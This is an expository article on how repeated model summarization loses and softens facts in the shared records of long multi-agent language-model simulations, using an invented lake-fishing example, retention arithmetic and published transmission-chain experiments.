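# How repeated summarization distorts the record of long multi-agent simulations

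## What is summarized in a long multi-agent run

A multi-agent simulation with language models is a program in which several agents, each controlled by a language model, interact over many turns. An agent may represent a person, a household, a firm or a state. On each agent's turn, the program sends the model a description of the agent's situation, and the model writes what the agent says or does next. Another part of the program, the environment, works out the consequences and passes them on to the other agents. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes users who want to compare AI systems, users who want a good story, and users who want a model of real social processes. Users who want a story can accept a history that changes when it is retold, but the other two groups can't.

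Language models retain nothing between calls, so any information an agent needs about the past must be in the text that the program sends it on that turn. The model's context window limits the length of that text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal et al., 2023) gave GPT-4's window as 8,000 tokens. A year later, *Evaluating Character Understanding of Large Language Models via Character Profiling* (Yuan, Yuan et al., 2024) could use GPT-4 Turbo's window of 128,000 tokens, and newer models accept more.

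Long runs fill even large context windows. In *E²Sim* (Gong, Yin and colleagues, 2026), ten actors produced 3,600 action records over sixty simulated days. If each record, with the talk around it, takes 300 tokens (an assumed figure), the history reaches about 1.1 million tokens by the last day. If every actor read the whole history so far on every turn, the model would process nearly two billion tokens over the run. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, also cites findings that models recall material from the middle of a long text less reliably than material from its beginning or end, and argues that a larger window only delays the problem. So the people who build long runs shorten the history, and they mostly have a model do it.

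### Three places where the past is stored

The raw log is the complete, unedited record of what the agents said and did and how the environment responded. It costs almost nothing to store on disk, but the agents don't normally see all of it. The shared record is the environment's account of past events and the current state of the world, and all agents get their information from it. A private memory holds what one agent has kept of its own experience. Two well-known designs use these stores differently.

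In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) put 25 agents in a small simulated town for two days of game time and gave each a memory stream, a time-stamped list of sentences about what the agent had done or perceived. When an agent has to act, a scoring rule selects entries for the prompt by adding up scores for how recently the agent used each entry, how important the model rated it from 1 to 10, and how close it is in meaning to the present situation. Once the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, the model also writes reflections. It receives the latest 100 entries, proposes three questions about them, and draws conclusions from the entries retrieved for those questions, for instance that the agent Klaus Mueller is devoted to his research on gentrification. Reflections are also added to the stream, so later ones can build on earlier ones, which is a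 form of summarizing summaries. However, each reflection includes pointers to the entries it is based on, and those entries remain in the stream.

The same paper gives an example of summarizing an agent's memories instead of retrieving them, using Isabella, who works in a café. When the program condensed all her experiences and then asked what she was passionate about, the answer was about collaborating on projects and keeping a café tidy. Retrieval from the full stream brought up the Valentine's Day party.

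Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library, relies much more on the environment. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which agents state in plain English what they are trying to do. A separate model, called the Game Master after the role in tabletop role-playing games, determines the outcome and writes an event statement, such as that Alice went shopping and ran into Bob. It also tracks "grounded variables" such as money or votes, and sends each agent an observation of the events that agent could have noticed. The agents store these observations in private memories. In the 2025 redesign, the Game Master, like the agents, consists of exchangeable components, so the designer can choose how much of the world to represent in program code and how much in free text.

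The raw log contains each event statement in its original wording. In a simulated world, there is no further fact to check that statement against. The shared record is the Game Master's running description of where everyone is and the current situation, and it can come to conflict with the event statements it was based on.

An error in the shared record is harder to notice than one in an agent's private memory, and it affects more of the run. If one agent's private memory changes a theft into a loan, the other agents still remember a theft and contradict that agent when the matter comes up, and a researcher who questions all of them notices that the accounts differ. If the same error is in the shared record, these signs fade. An agent that kept its own note of the theft may object for a while, but every agent that relies on the record now has the same story, so their agreement is not evidence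 that the story is true. The Game Master uses the same text to rule on later actions, so it may decide that the owner has no right to take the goods back. A researcher with forty runs to review often reads the record instead of the log. Du describes a loop in single agents, where decisions determine what enters memory and memory shapes the next decisions, and a shared record puts all the agents and the Game Master in the same loop.

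### A constructed example: four villages on a lake

The following example is invented to give us something definite to count. Four villages, A, B, C and D, share a lake. An agent plays each village, and a model keeps the shared record. B has promised C that it will take 10 tonnes of fish. In round 12, B takes 25 tonnes and writes, in the text submitted with its action, that it wanted to sell before prices fell. C then fines B.

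By round 40 the shared record has one sentence left about the affair: "Tensions over quotas were resolved." Set against the raw log, it does this to the eight facts of the case:

| Fact | Raw log | Late summary |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | B | missing |
| Victim | C | missing |
| Promise | B promised C to take 10 tonnes | altered to "quotas" |
| Act | B broke the promise by overfishing | altered to "tensions" |
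| Amount | 25 tonnes | missing |
| Round | 12 | missing |
| Stated motive | to sell before prices fell | missing |
| Response | C fined B | altered to "resolved" |

None of the eight survives in correct form, but the sentence reads well, and a reader without the log would have no reason to doubt it.

B wrote this reason, but it may not explain what the model did, since models' written explanations can diverge from the computation that produced their answers. A good record therefore keeps the motive as something B stated rather than as a finding about B.

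*Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) puts the agent's position in formal terms. Let s be the true state of the world, h the full history and m the summary. An agent that works from a summary acts on P(s | m), the probability of each state given the summary, and not on P(s | h). Because the model writes m from h,

I(s; m) ≤ I(s; h),

where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Summarizing can't add information about the state of the world. The same derivation shows that P(s | m) is a weighted average over all histories that could have led to the same summary. For the sentence about tensions these include histories in which C broke the promise, or D did, or nobody did and two villages had merely misread a rule. An agent that must decide in round 41 whether to trust B gets almost nothing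 from it.

### One rewrite, step by step

A rewrite is one pass in which a model turns an existing summary, with or without new events, into a new summary. In a running simulation it usually goes like this:

1. The program detects that a round has ended, or that the text has reached its length limit.
2. It assembles a prompt from the current summary, the events since the last rewrite, and an instruction that may set a maximum length.
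3. The model writes a new summary from that prompt.
4. The program stores the result as the new memory and empties the list of recent events.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, who built a benchmark for agents that run over many sessions, write this as an update rule:

M(t+1) = U(M(t), H(t))

M(t) is the memory at step t, H(t) the new events, and U the procedure that writes the next memory. U includes the model, its prompt and any word limit, so replacing the model halfway through a run changes U.

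The rule doesn't include H(t−1) or any earlier H, so older events reach the new memory only through M(t). If the villages' program rewrites the record after every round, the events of round 12 have gone through 28 passes by the time the agents read it in round 40. The first pass summarizes the events, and each of the other 27 summarizes a previous summary. If the program rewrites the record after every fourth round, starting with round 12, there are 7 passes.

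How does a record get from the raw log to "tensions"? One constructed path has three versions, with some uneventful rewrites between them:

- "B promised C to take 10 tonnes but took 25, and C fined it."
- "B exceeded its quota and paid a fine."
- "Tensions over quotas were resolved."

Each version is a tolerable summary of the one before. The first leaves out the round and the motive, which is an omission. The second turns a promise to a particular neighbour into a quota, which is an alteration, since the fact remains but in a changed form. It also has B paying the fine. The log shows C imposing a fine but does not show B paying it, so the payment is an insertion, a statement that the raw log does not support. The last rewrite uses this insertion as its source and turns the paid fine into a resolved dispute.

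Softening also occurs along the path. This alteration makes a harmful act look milder, less deliberate or less clearly someone's doing. For example, "exceeded its quota" could describe a miscount, and "tensions" leaves out who caused them.

Summaries lose useful information partly because the model has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what later rounds will need. Zhu and colleagues treat this timing as the root of such losses. B's remark about prices seems like incidental detail in round 13, but it is the most useful thing in the file if prices are about to fall again in round 35.

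### In place, in layers, or in one pass

The four steps above describe in-place rewriting, in which each new summary replaces the old one and is the only summary available to the next rewrite. *Recursively Summarizing Enables Long-Term Dialogue Memory in Large Language Models* (2023) used an early version for chatbots, producing each new memory from the old memory and the conversation since. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a system for agents that navigate by sight and written instructions. While the agent works towards a goal, new interactions go unabridged into a recent segment and the memory stays unchanged. When the goal is completed, the model writes a replacement memory and the program clears the segment. If the program also saves a raw log, the cleared interactions aren't lost, but the next rewrite doesn't read that log.

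In layered summarization, the program cuts the history into chunks, has the model summarize each one, then merges the summaries in groups, repeating until a single text remains. The method comes from book summarization, where Chang and colleagues call it hierarchical merging and call the in-place method incremental updating. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) still used both methods for books longer than the model's context window. With 64 chunks and merges of four at a time, every chunk goes through one summary and three merges. Under in-place rewriting, the first chunk goes through 64 passes and the last through one, so the oldest events fare worst. But in the layered method, the model summarizes a later chunk without knowing what came before. If B's promise is in one chunk and its catch in the next, the second summary may mention a large catch but not that it broke a promise.

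A one-pass summary is written directly from the raw log. It can still leave things out or get them wrong, but it can't inherit mistakes from an earlier summary. The method works only if the log fits in the model's context window. Yuan and colleagues tried all three methods with GPT-4 Turbo on 47 novels short enough to fit, and had another model grade the character profiles against profiles based on literary experts' analyses. On a scale from 1 to 5, the one-pass profiles averaged 3.95, the layered ones 3.69 and the in-place ones 3.62. But the in-place profiles did best when the test was to recognize why a character had made a decision, with 61% of answers correct against 57% for one pass and 52% for layers.

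*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for single agents that distil lessons from past tasks. Agents did better with a memory the model wrote in one pass over all the task histories than with one it updated batch by batch from the same histories, so the difference must come from the updating. The memories held lessons for solving puzzles rather than a record of who did what to whom, so the result applies to shared records only by analogy.

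### Drift and two faults that resemble it

Cumulative drift is the growing difference between the raw log and the summary over successive rewrites. Du calls the loss of rare details over repeated compression "summarization drift". An agent can also get round 12 wrong for reasons other than drift.

The program may fail to show the model a fact that is still in memory. After thirty rounds of fishing disputes, a search for B's conduct can return six similar entries and miss the one that matters. To separate this problem, called crowding-out, from drift, Zhu and colleagues count a fact as lost in compression if it is no longer in memory at the last checkpoint, and they measure crowding-out only on facts whose correct value is still there.

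An agent may also use an outdated value. Suppose that B and C lower the limit from 10 tonnes to 8 in round 20, and an agent still cites 10 in round 30. The record may well contain both figures, each correct for its time. Questions about the history of the limit, such as how often it has changed, are even harder to answer because they require the whole series of updates.

Better search can fix the first fault, and dating entries clearly helps with the second, but neither restores what a rewrite has removed. *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that after a system has dropped, compressed or overwritten an entry, later retrieval may be impossible. For the lake, this is true of every store except the raw log. An omission can also look like the use of an outdated fact. If a rewrite strips the round numbers from the two limits, an agent can no longer tell which one is in force and may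 use the old one.

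## Estimating how the loss grows with the length of a run

Anyone who plans a long run needs a rough idea of how much early history will still be in the record at the end, and simple arithmetic can give one before the run starts. Let q be the retention rate, the share of facts present before a rewrite that are still present and correct after it. If q is the same for every rewrite, and a fact that has survived so far is neither safer nor less safe next time, the expected share left after k rewrites is

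S(k) = q^k.

| Retention rate per rewrite | Left after 10 rewrites | Left after 50 rewrites | Rewrites until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% | 69 |
| 0.98 | 82% | 36% | 34 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% | 14 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 0.80 | 11% | under 0.01% | 3 |

These rates are illustrative, not measured. A model that keeps 95% of the facts in each rewrite looks reliable in a single test, but after 50 rewrites only about 8% of the facts remain. For half to remain, it would need to keep about 98.6% each time.

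Small errors in estimating q also compound. Suppose a tester gives the model a summary containing 100 facts and finds 95 of them in the rewrite. The 95% confidence interval for q runs from about 0.89 to 0.98, so the forecast share of early facts that survive 50 rewrites runs from 0.3% to 36%. With a test this small, the tester can't predict whether the record will keep about a third of its early facts or almost none.

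Most questions also depend on more than one fact. To know in round 40 that village B broke its promise, an agent needs the actor, the promise and the act. If the model rewrites the record every round, each fact has a 24% chance of surviving the 28 passes at q = 0.95. The chance that all three survive is 1.3% if they survive independently of one another, and 24% if the model always keeps or drops them together. Real rewrites presumably fall somewhere between. If the model rewrites the record every fourth round, there are only 7 passes, and the range becomes 34% to 70%.

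### Passes per event under three schedules

The exponent is the number of passes, not rounds, so it depends on the schedule. For example, a program might summarize a run of 1,000 rounds in blocks of 20, with each round producing 300 tokens (6,000 per block) and each summary being 2,000 tokens long.

| Schedule | Passes for the first block | Passes for the last block | Shortening per pass | First-block facts left if every pass keeps 95% |
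|---|---|---|---|---|
| In place | 50 | 1 | 3 to 1, then 4 to 1 | 8% |
| Layers of ten | 3 | 3 | 3 to 1, 10 to 1, 5 to 1 | 86% |
| One pass | 1 | 1 | 150 to 1 | 95% |

At q = 0.95, in-place rewriting keeps an average of 35% of the facts across all the blocks, and most of those are recent. The layered method takes three passes. The first summarizes each block, the second merges the 50 summaries into five, and the third merges those five into one.

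The last column of the table makes the methods with few passes look better than they are, because q is lower for a pass that compresses more. An in-place pass reduces 8,000 tokens (the old summary and a new block) to 2,000. A one-pass summary has to reduce 300,000 tokens to the same length, so it is unlikely to keep 95% of the detail.

If in-place rewriting really keeps 95% of the facts at each rewrite, 8% of those in the first block survive to the end. A one-pass summary therefore preserves the opening of the run better if it keeps more than 8% of those facts, and the layered method does so if each of its passes keeps more than about 43%. To preserve more of the whole run than in-place rewriting does, a one-pass summary has to keep more than 35% of the facts, and each layered pass more than about 71%. In-place rewriting therefore suits someone who mostly needs the recent past better than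 someone who needs to know how a conflict began.

### The limit set by length

A maximum summary length limits how much all three schedules can preserve. If stating a fact takes ten tokens, a 2,000-token summary holds 200 facts. At four facts per round, the 1,000-round run produces 4,000 facts, so the final summary can contain at most 5% of them, however good the model is.

A fixed record length makes a retention rate of 0.95 hard to sustain. Once an in-place record is full, each pass starts with 200 old facts and 80 new ones and has to end with 200. If the model treats old and new facts alike, each has a 71% chance of staying, and by the end of the run 97% of the facts in the record come from the last 200 rounds. The model could keep 95% of the old facts, but those 190 facts would leave room for only 10 of the 80 new ones. Using q^k with a high q for a fixed-length record therefore requires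 checking that the record has room for new events.

A layered or one-pass summary of the same length could hold four facts from each block, spread evenly over the run. An even spread may not be desirable, since one promise may matter more than thirty ordinary catches. A summarizer can also save space without much loss by combining facts. For example, "B took 8 to 10 tonnes in each of the first eleven rounds" replaces eleven entries. The 5% limit applies to facts stated one by one and does not limit how useful the summary is.

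### Why the first few rewrites mislead

So far every fact has had the same chance of surviving, which is unlikely to be true. A village's name appears in many sentences, while a figure such as 25 tonnes may appear once. Suppose half the facts have q = 0.99 and the other half q = 0.80. The first rewrite keeps 89.5% of them on average. Someone who puts that average into the formula forecasts 33% after 10 rewrites and 0.4% after 50. The correct shares are

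(0.99^10 + 0.80^10) / 2 = 51% and (0.99^50 + 0.80^50) / 2 = 30%.

Fragile facts disappear early and durable ones remain, so the average retention rate rises as the run goes on. By the eleventh rewrite it is about 97%, even though the model has not become better at summarizing. A tester who starts measuring at that point would conclude that the record is nearly stable, which is true only of the facts still in it. A fragile fact that enters in round 500 still has a 20% chance of disappearing at each rewrite.

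A forecast from the average retention rate is too pessimistic when facts differ in durability and too optimistic when rewrites differ in quality. Suppose 49 rewrites each keep 99% of the facts and one keeps only 30%, perhaps because the program cut off the model's output. The average rate is 97.6%, which would leave 30% of the facts after 50 rewrites, but multiplying the actual rates gives 18%. In a real run, durability and rewrite quality probably both vary.

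The pass that first puts an event into the summary is also a special case, because it works from a long transcript and the later ones mostly from text that is already short. Zhu and colleagues count both facts lost when the system first writes them and facts lost in later rewriting as compression loss. With w for the share that survives the first writing, the formula becomes

S(k) = w · q^(k−1).

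If the first pass keeps 60% of the facts (w = 0.60) and each later pass keeps 98% of those remaining (q = 0.98), half the facts are left after 10 passes and 22% after 50. A forecast that assumed every pass keeps only 60% would put the share left after 10 passes at 0.6%. It is therefore worth estimating w and q separately, which takes at least two passes over the same events.

Even this version assumes that the rest of the summary has no influence on each fact. Besides the loss at first writing and the damage from editing entries in place, Zhang and colleagues identify a separate effect, in which earlier, imperfect entries bias how the model handles the next batch. In the lake example, a record that already describes the villages as friendly may lead the model to summarize B's next large catch as an accident. Errors then arrive in clusters, which q^k can't represent.

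### Softening as a chain with two states

Survival is the wrong measure for a fact that stays in the record in a milder form. Suppose that the record describes a betrayal either sharply ("B broke its promise to C") or softly ("B exceeded its quota"). At each rewrite a sharp description turns soft with probability 0.10, and a soft one turns sharp with probability 0.02. If p(k) is the chance that the description is soft after k rewrites, then

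p(k+1) = 0.10 + 0.88 · p(k).

The 0.88 is 1 − 0.10 − 0.02. Starting from a sharp description, the solution is

p(k) = (0.10 / 0.12) · (1 − 0.88^k),

which gives 39% after 5 rewrites, 60% after 10 and 77% after 20, and levels off near 83%. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, derive the same limit for learners who pass one of two languages down the generations. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the two error rates. If both were ten times smaller, the soft share would still approach 83%, but much more slowly.

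The survival formula is a special case of this chain in which the probability of recovery is zero. Once "25 tonnes" is missing from the record, a model without the log will almost never restore the right number. Softening can be reversed, since a model may turn "exceeded its quota" back into a broken promise. But without the log the model is guessing, and it may make the same guess about a village that did nothing wrong.

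Reversible and irreversible softening give similar results over a short run. If softened descriptions never revert, 65% are soft after 10 rewrites, compared with 60% in the chain above, a difference too small to detect reliably with a few dozen planted events. After 50 rewrites, the shares are 99.5% and 83%.

How the first summary described an event also stops mattering after enough rewrites. If the event was a harmless miscount and the first summary described it softly, the description is still soft after 10 rewrites with probability 88%, compared with 60% for the betrayal. After 50 rewrites, both probabilities are 83%, and the other 17% of descriptions make the event sound like a deliberate wrong. A reader can then no longer tell from the tone whether the event was a miscount or a betrayal.

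### Convergence on what the model expects

The main result of Griffiths and Kalish may explain where such error rates come from. In iterated learning, each learner sees data produced by the previous learner, forms a hypothesis about what generated the data, and produces new data for the next learner. In their paper, the hypotheses are languages and the data are utterances. For a shared record, the hypothesis would be the model's reading of what happened, and the data would be the text of the summary.

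Each of their learners has a prior P(h), the probability it gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data. After seeing data d it combines the prior with the evidence by Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) · P(h) / P(d).

If each learner then draws its hypothesis at random according to these updated probabilities, the chain converges on the prior. After enough generations, the chance that a learner holds a given hypothesis equals the probability it would have given that hypothesis with no data, whatever the first learner saw.

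The reason is that the original data enter the chain once, while the prior has an influence at every step. The prior is also the only distribution that a further step leaves unchanged. If hypotheses already follow the prior, the data they generate have probabilities P(d), and averaging the next learner's updated beliefs over those data gives the prior back:

Σ P(h | d) · P(d) = P(h), summed over all d.

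For the betrayal, a limit of 83% soft would mean that the model's prior, without any information about the case, gives such an incident a five-in-six chance of being mild. More informative data don't change the limit. In the paper's simulations, learners chose among 260 small artificial languages after seeing one to ten examples. With more examples, each language lasted longer, but the long-run frequencies still matched the prior. If summaries behaved like this, longer ones would slow the drift toward the limit without changing the limit itself.

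The result changes if each learner picks the single most probable hypothesis. Hypotheses with high prior probability then end up with more than their prior share, and the number of examples each learner sees affects the endpoint. In one simulation, the prior gave half its weight to four regular languages and spread the other half over 256 irregular ones. Learners who saw one or two examples never adopted an irregular language, but irregular languages began to appear with three examples. A program that always has its model write the most probable next word is loosely similar to a learner that picks the most probable hypothesis. By analogy, an unusual event might disappear from a very short record instead of settling at some low frequency.

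The proof has conditions, and a simulation can break most of them:

- All learners share one prior and one way of producing data. Replacing the summarizing model halfway through a run changes both.
- Each learner receives data only from its predecessor, or from a random member of a large population. A running simulation also adds new events every round.
- Learners know how likely each hypothesis is to produce each piece of data.
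- The chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. An omitted number breaks this condition, since there is almost no way back to it.

New events do the most to limit how far the record drifts. A 2014 article co-written by Daniel Navarro (listed in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography) revisits the claim that the structure of the world doesn't affect where such chains end. When what learners see also depends on the world they talk about, the endpoint depends on that world as well as on the prior. If the villages on the lake keep breaking promises, new betrayals keep entering the record, and its overall picture can't drift all the way to the model's expectations. The account of a single betrayal in round 12 has less protection, because nothing in round 500 has to refer to it.

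No one has shown that a language model that rewrites a summary behaves like a Bayesian learner. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) warn against assuming that these models have priors in the way people do. To measure an attractor, they define it as the fixed point of a recurrence like the one for p(k), which requires no theory of what the model believes. The Bayesian result is best taken as a reason to test what a model writes when the summary gives it little information, because long chains may converge on that text.

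### What information theory rules out

A more general result holds for any summarizer, Bayesian or not. Let L be the raw log and M(k) the summary after k passes. If the model writes each summary from the previous one and nothing else, the data-processing inequality gives

I(L; M(k)) ≤ I(L; M(k−1)),

where I is mutual information, as before. Acharjee, Aich and colleagues (2025), in *Who Remembers What?*, use it to analyse chains in which people and language models summarize one another's summaries. On average, no rewrite can restore information about the log that an earlier one removed.

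If the betrayal and the miscount are equally likely, the log provides one bit of information, enough to determine which one happened. At the error rates above, the tone of the description provides 0.69 bits after one rewrite and about 0.08 after ten.

The inequality rules out an increase in information but doesn't imply a strict decrease, as Acharjee and colleagues stress. A rewrite loses nothing if it copies the old summary word for word or rephrases it without merging any distinctions. The inequality also doesn't give a rate of loss, so it can't replace an estimate of q. And it applies to averages over many runs, not to each run. In a single run, a model may happen to guess correctly that B broke a promise, even though such guesses add no information on average.

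A record can also mislead its readers before it has lost any mutual information. If a model always wrote "tensions" for a broken promise and never used the word for anything else, the summary would perfectly preserve the distinction between broken promises and other events, but an agent that didn't know this convention would still be misled.

The inequality stops applying when the summarizer can reread the raw log, because the new summary then depends on L as well as M(k−1). It can contain more information about the run than the previous summary did, but no more than the log does. If the record says "tensions" and the model looks up round 12, it can write "B promised C 10 tonnes and took 25". This repair isn't guaranteed, since the model may look up the wrong round or not look at all. A one-pass summary always starts from the source, and Zhang and colleagues found no decay when they repeated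 one-pass consolidation for 50 rounds.

New events can also make a rewrite slightly less dependent on the previous summary. If C complains in round 30 that B once took 25 tonnes, the next rewrite receives that number again from C's private memory. Agents that keep their own notes can restore facts that the shared record has lost, if they have a reason to bring them up.

### When agents act on the altered record

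All these formulas compare the record with a fixed log, but in a running simulation the record also influences what the log will contain. In the formal model of *Meta-Cognitive Memory Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the agent acts on its summary, the action changes the state of the world, and the next summary includes the action and what the agent observed afterwards. An error in the summary can therefore change later events as well as the record of them. The paper's experiments use single agents, so extending the model to several agents that share one record is an inference from how such programs work, not a measured result.

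Suppose that in round 41 on the lake, B asks the others to let it take 20 tonnes. C reads that tensions over quotas were resolved, sees no reason to object, and agrees. B takes the fish, C doesn't fine it, and the next summary correctly records that B and C cooperated. Their cooperation fits the mistaken account of round 12, so later rewrites are less likely to correct that mistake. With an accurate record, C might have refused, and the log from round 41 onwards would have been different.

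Even a small influence adds up over a long run. Suppose a wrong sentence changes a village's decision in 2% of the rounds in which the village reads it. Over 50 rounds, the chance that it changes at least one of that village's decisions is 64%. With four villages, each affected independently, the chance of at least one changed decision is 98%. Most of those changes may be trivial, but an error made early in the run has the most rounds in which to cause an important one.

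The loop can also correct the error. B might try the same trick again, and C might find its own note of the first time. Their dispute would then put the old betrayal back into the record. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the agents have private memories and whether the altered account suits them.

A record can therefore match its log closely and still have changed the result of the run. A researcher who checks the summary of rounds 41 to 60 against the log may find every sentence correct, because the log contains the cooperation that the earlier error made possible. Restoring the true account of round 12 at that point corrects the text but does not replace the fish the lake has already lost.

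## Measured losses when a fixed text is rewritten

The formulas for survival need a measured retention rate. One way to get it is to have models repeatedly rewrite a single text, with no new events to add. Researchers call this a transmission chain, after the children's game of telephone. The first model receives a text and an instruction, and each later model receives only what the previous one wrote. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies repeated paraphrase and translation, is so named because each version depends only on the one before. Rewriting a shared record in place works the same way, except that new events are also added.

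### Where repeated rewriting takes a text

Perez and colleagues passed 20 human-written texts through chains of 50 steps. They ran five chains per text for every combination of six models and three instructions, for a total of 1,800 chains. The instructions were to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. Software scored every version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language, from 0 to 1), positivity (from −1 to 1), difficulty (roughly the years of schooling a reader needs) and length in characters.

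None of these scores counts facts. A rewrite in which B fined C, instead of C fining B, could leave all four almost unchanged. What the chains do reveal is attractors, and the method works for any property that someone can score. For each combination of model, instruction and property, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts the score at the end of a chain from the score at the start:

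final = I + s · initial

I is the intercept and s the slope. With I = 0 and s = 1, texts would end where they began on average. With s = 0, the starting score would make no difference to the prediction. If the output of one 50-step chain becomes the input of another, the same line applies again, and as long as s lies between −1 and 1 the predicted score settles at

position = I / (1 − s).

The strength of the attractor is 1 − s. Suppose, with invented numbers, that I = 0.3 and s = 0.4 for positivity. The attractor then lies at 0.5 and has a strength of 0.6. A grim text that starts at −0.8 reaches −0.02 after one chain and 0.29 after two. A cheerful text that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.66 after one chain and 0.56 after two.

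A strength means little unless the number of steps it covers is also given. The softening model in the previous section has the same form, with a slope of 0.88 per rewrite. Over 50 rewrites the slope shrinks to 0.002, so the strength, which is one minus the slope, is 0.12 for one rewrite and 0.998 for 50.

The instruction affected both the strength and the position of the attractors. Attractors were strongest under "continue" and weakest under "rephrase". The attractor for positivity was also higher under the two looser instructions than under "rephrase", so more freedom made the texts more positive as well as more alike. Toxicity fell towards zero very quickly and had the strongest attractors of the four properties, while positivity under "rephrase" stayed close to its original spread.

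Results also varied by model. On average, texts got shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B and longer with Mixtral and GPT-4o-mini. The effect of a single rewrite also did not reliably predict the effect of a long chain. Under the "take inspiration" instruction, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama-3-8B's at the first step, but by the ninth step Llama-3-8B's was much less toxic than Mistral-7B's.

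A high attractor strength doesn't prove that texts gather around one point, because the slope also falls when final scores are noisy and have little to do with where the text started. The method gives an attractor for any slope between −1 and 1, and every combination in the experiment had one. With both Llama-3 models, positivity split into two clusters, and a single calculated position may fall in the gap between them. Perez and colleagues checked their estimates by predicting the scores at step 50 from the first ten steps, and judged by eye that the predictions fitted.

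Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) show the convergence more directly in *Lost Before Translation*. They ran Gemini 3.0 Flash in chains of 100 steps, telling it at each step to share "the important parts" with the next agent. Ten starting texts gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners, with wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the texts began 4.81 points apart and ended 0.60 apart, all near 4.4. The gap between the more assertive half and the less assertive half shrank from 3.06 points to 0.25, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.08 and a strength of about 0.92. If a shared record behaved like this, "B may have overfished" and "B certainly overfished" would end up sounding about equally sure.

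### How many facts survive, and how fast they go

Ghafouri and Ferrara also counted facts. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, marked 26 pieces of information in it, and ran 100 chains of 100 steps. On average, 8.8 pieces (34%) survived, with nearly all the loss in the first 20 steps. The text shrank to about 50 words.

Over those first 20 steps, the average retention rate was about 95% per step. Extending that rate with q^k gives a forecast that less than 1% of the facts survive 100 steps. The forecast is wrong because some facts are much more durable than others, as in the earlier example with two kinds of fact. The city's name was in every final version. The vote count survived in 30% of cases and dates in 35%, while percentages, quotations, durations, hedges and people's claims all ended below 25%. Half of the hedges and claims were lost after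 one step.

If the same ranking held on the lake, B's stated motive would be at greater risk than the 25 tonnes, since quantities lasted well. However, the ranking comes from one article with one to four examples of each type. The city was also the article's subject, so a place mentioned in passing might not last as well.

A final request to rewrite the text for a human reader recovered almost none of the lost information (8.7 pieces before, 8.8 after), as one would expect from the data-processing inequality. The text can also keep changing after the number of facts levels off. In chains that began with three attributed viewpoints on data privacy, most of the viewpoints disappeared within 20 steps, but the share of abstract language about "frameworks" and "pillars" kept rising until the end.

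In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had a model translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. The documents were 100 to 200 words long, with 150 from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then split each version into single claims and checked them against the original. The share of claims that the original supports is called FActScore. It falls when claims are altered or added but not when they are omitted, so a version reduced to one sentence that the original supports would score perfectly.

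The loss depended heavily on the language. On the news articles, it was smallest through French and largest through Thai, and Llama-3.1-8B lost less than Mistral-7B. The average gradients of the score were −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai for Llama, and −0.007 and −0.038 for Mistral. These can't be losses per iteration averaged over the whole chain, because a hundred losses of 0.038 would add up to almost four times the full scale. They are therefore safer to use as a ranking than as values of 1 − q.

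One of the Thai chains shows the kind of distortion the scores measure. In the original, a lorry driver is fined after slabs fall off his vehicle and write off a car worth £50,000. By the tenth iteration, a bus is fined $50,000 after a rock comes loose from it. By the fiftieth, the rock has struck the bus, which receives $50,000 in compensation. The text still includes a falling object and the figure of 50,000, but the offender has become the victim.

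Three harder settings added languages and models:

| Setting | Translations per iteration | FActScore after 10 iterations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| French and Thai; Llama and Mistral | 3 | 0.063 | 0.04 |
| The same, plus Gemma-2-9B | 3 | 0.075 | 0.04 |
| French, Thai, Chinese and German; Llama and Mistral | 5 | 0.054 | 0.04 |

All three settings end at the same score because there was hardly anything left to lose by the tenth iteration. The setting with four languages lost accuracy fastest, which Mohamed and colleagues attribute to longer sequences of translation. Ten iterations involve 50 translations in that setting and 30 in each of the other two, so the comparison can't separate the effect of language variety from that of the number of translations.

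Adding models had no consistent effect. When Llama and Mistral shared the translation through Thai, the gradient was −0.035, much nearer to Mistral's than to Llama's. This makes sense if Llama can't restore what Mistral has already damaged. Adding Gemma slowed the loss in translation. But in a smaller test, where the models rephrased 30 English news articles instead of translating them, the mixture of all three did worst and Llama alone did best.

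Few simulations translate their records, so the rephrasing chains are the closer comparison. Factual accuracy in those chains fell more steadily and showed no clear sign of levelling off at the hundredth iteration. The fact count in the library chains did level off, but the two experiments used different models and instructions and measured different things, so a plateau can't be relied on.

### Model chains compared with human chains

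These losses look severe, but people retelling a text lose a great deal as well. Acharjee and colleagues compared the two with TransTrace, a dataset of 700 chains built from more than 200 paragraphs of news, medicine, law, science and encyclopedia text. In the human-only and model-only settings, five writers in turn each summarized the previous summary in 50 to 60 words. Three standard measures compare the results with the source, and higher is better for all of them:

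| Measure | Humans | LLaMA3 | Mistral-Saba | Compound Beta | Qwen2.5 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (does the summary follow from the source?) | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| BERTScore (closeness in meaning) | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| ROUGE (shared wording) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.23 |

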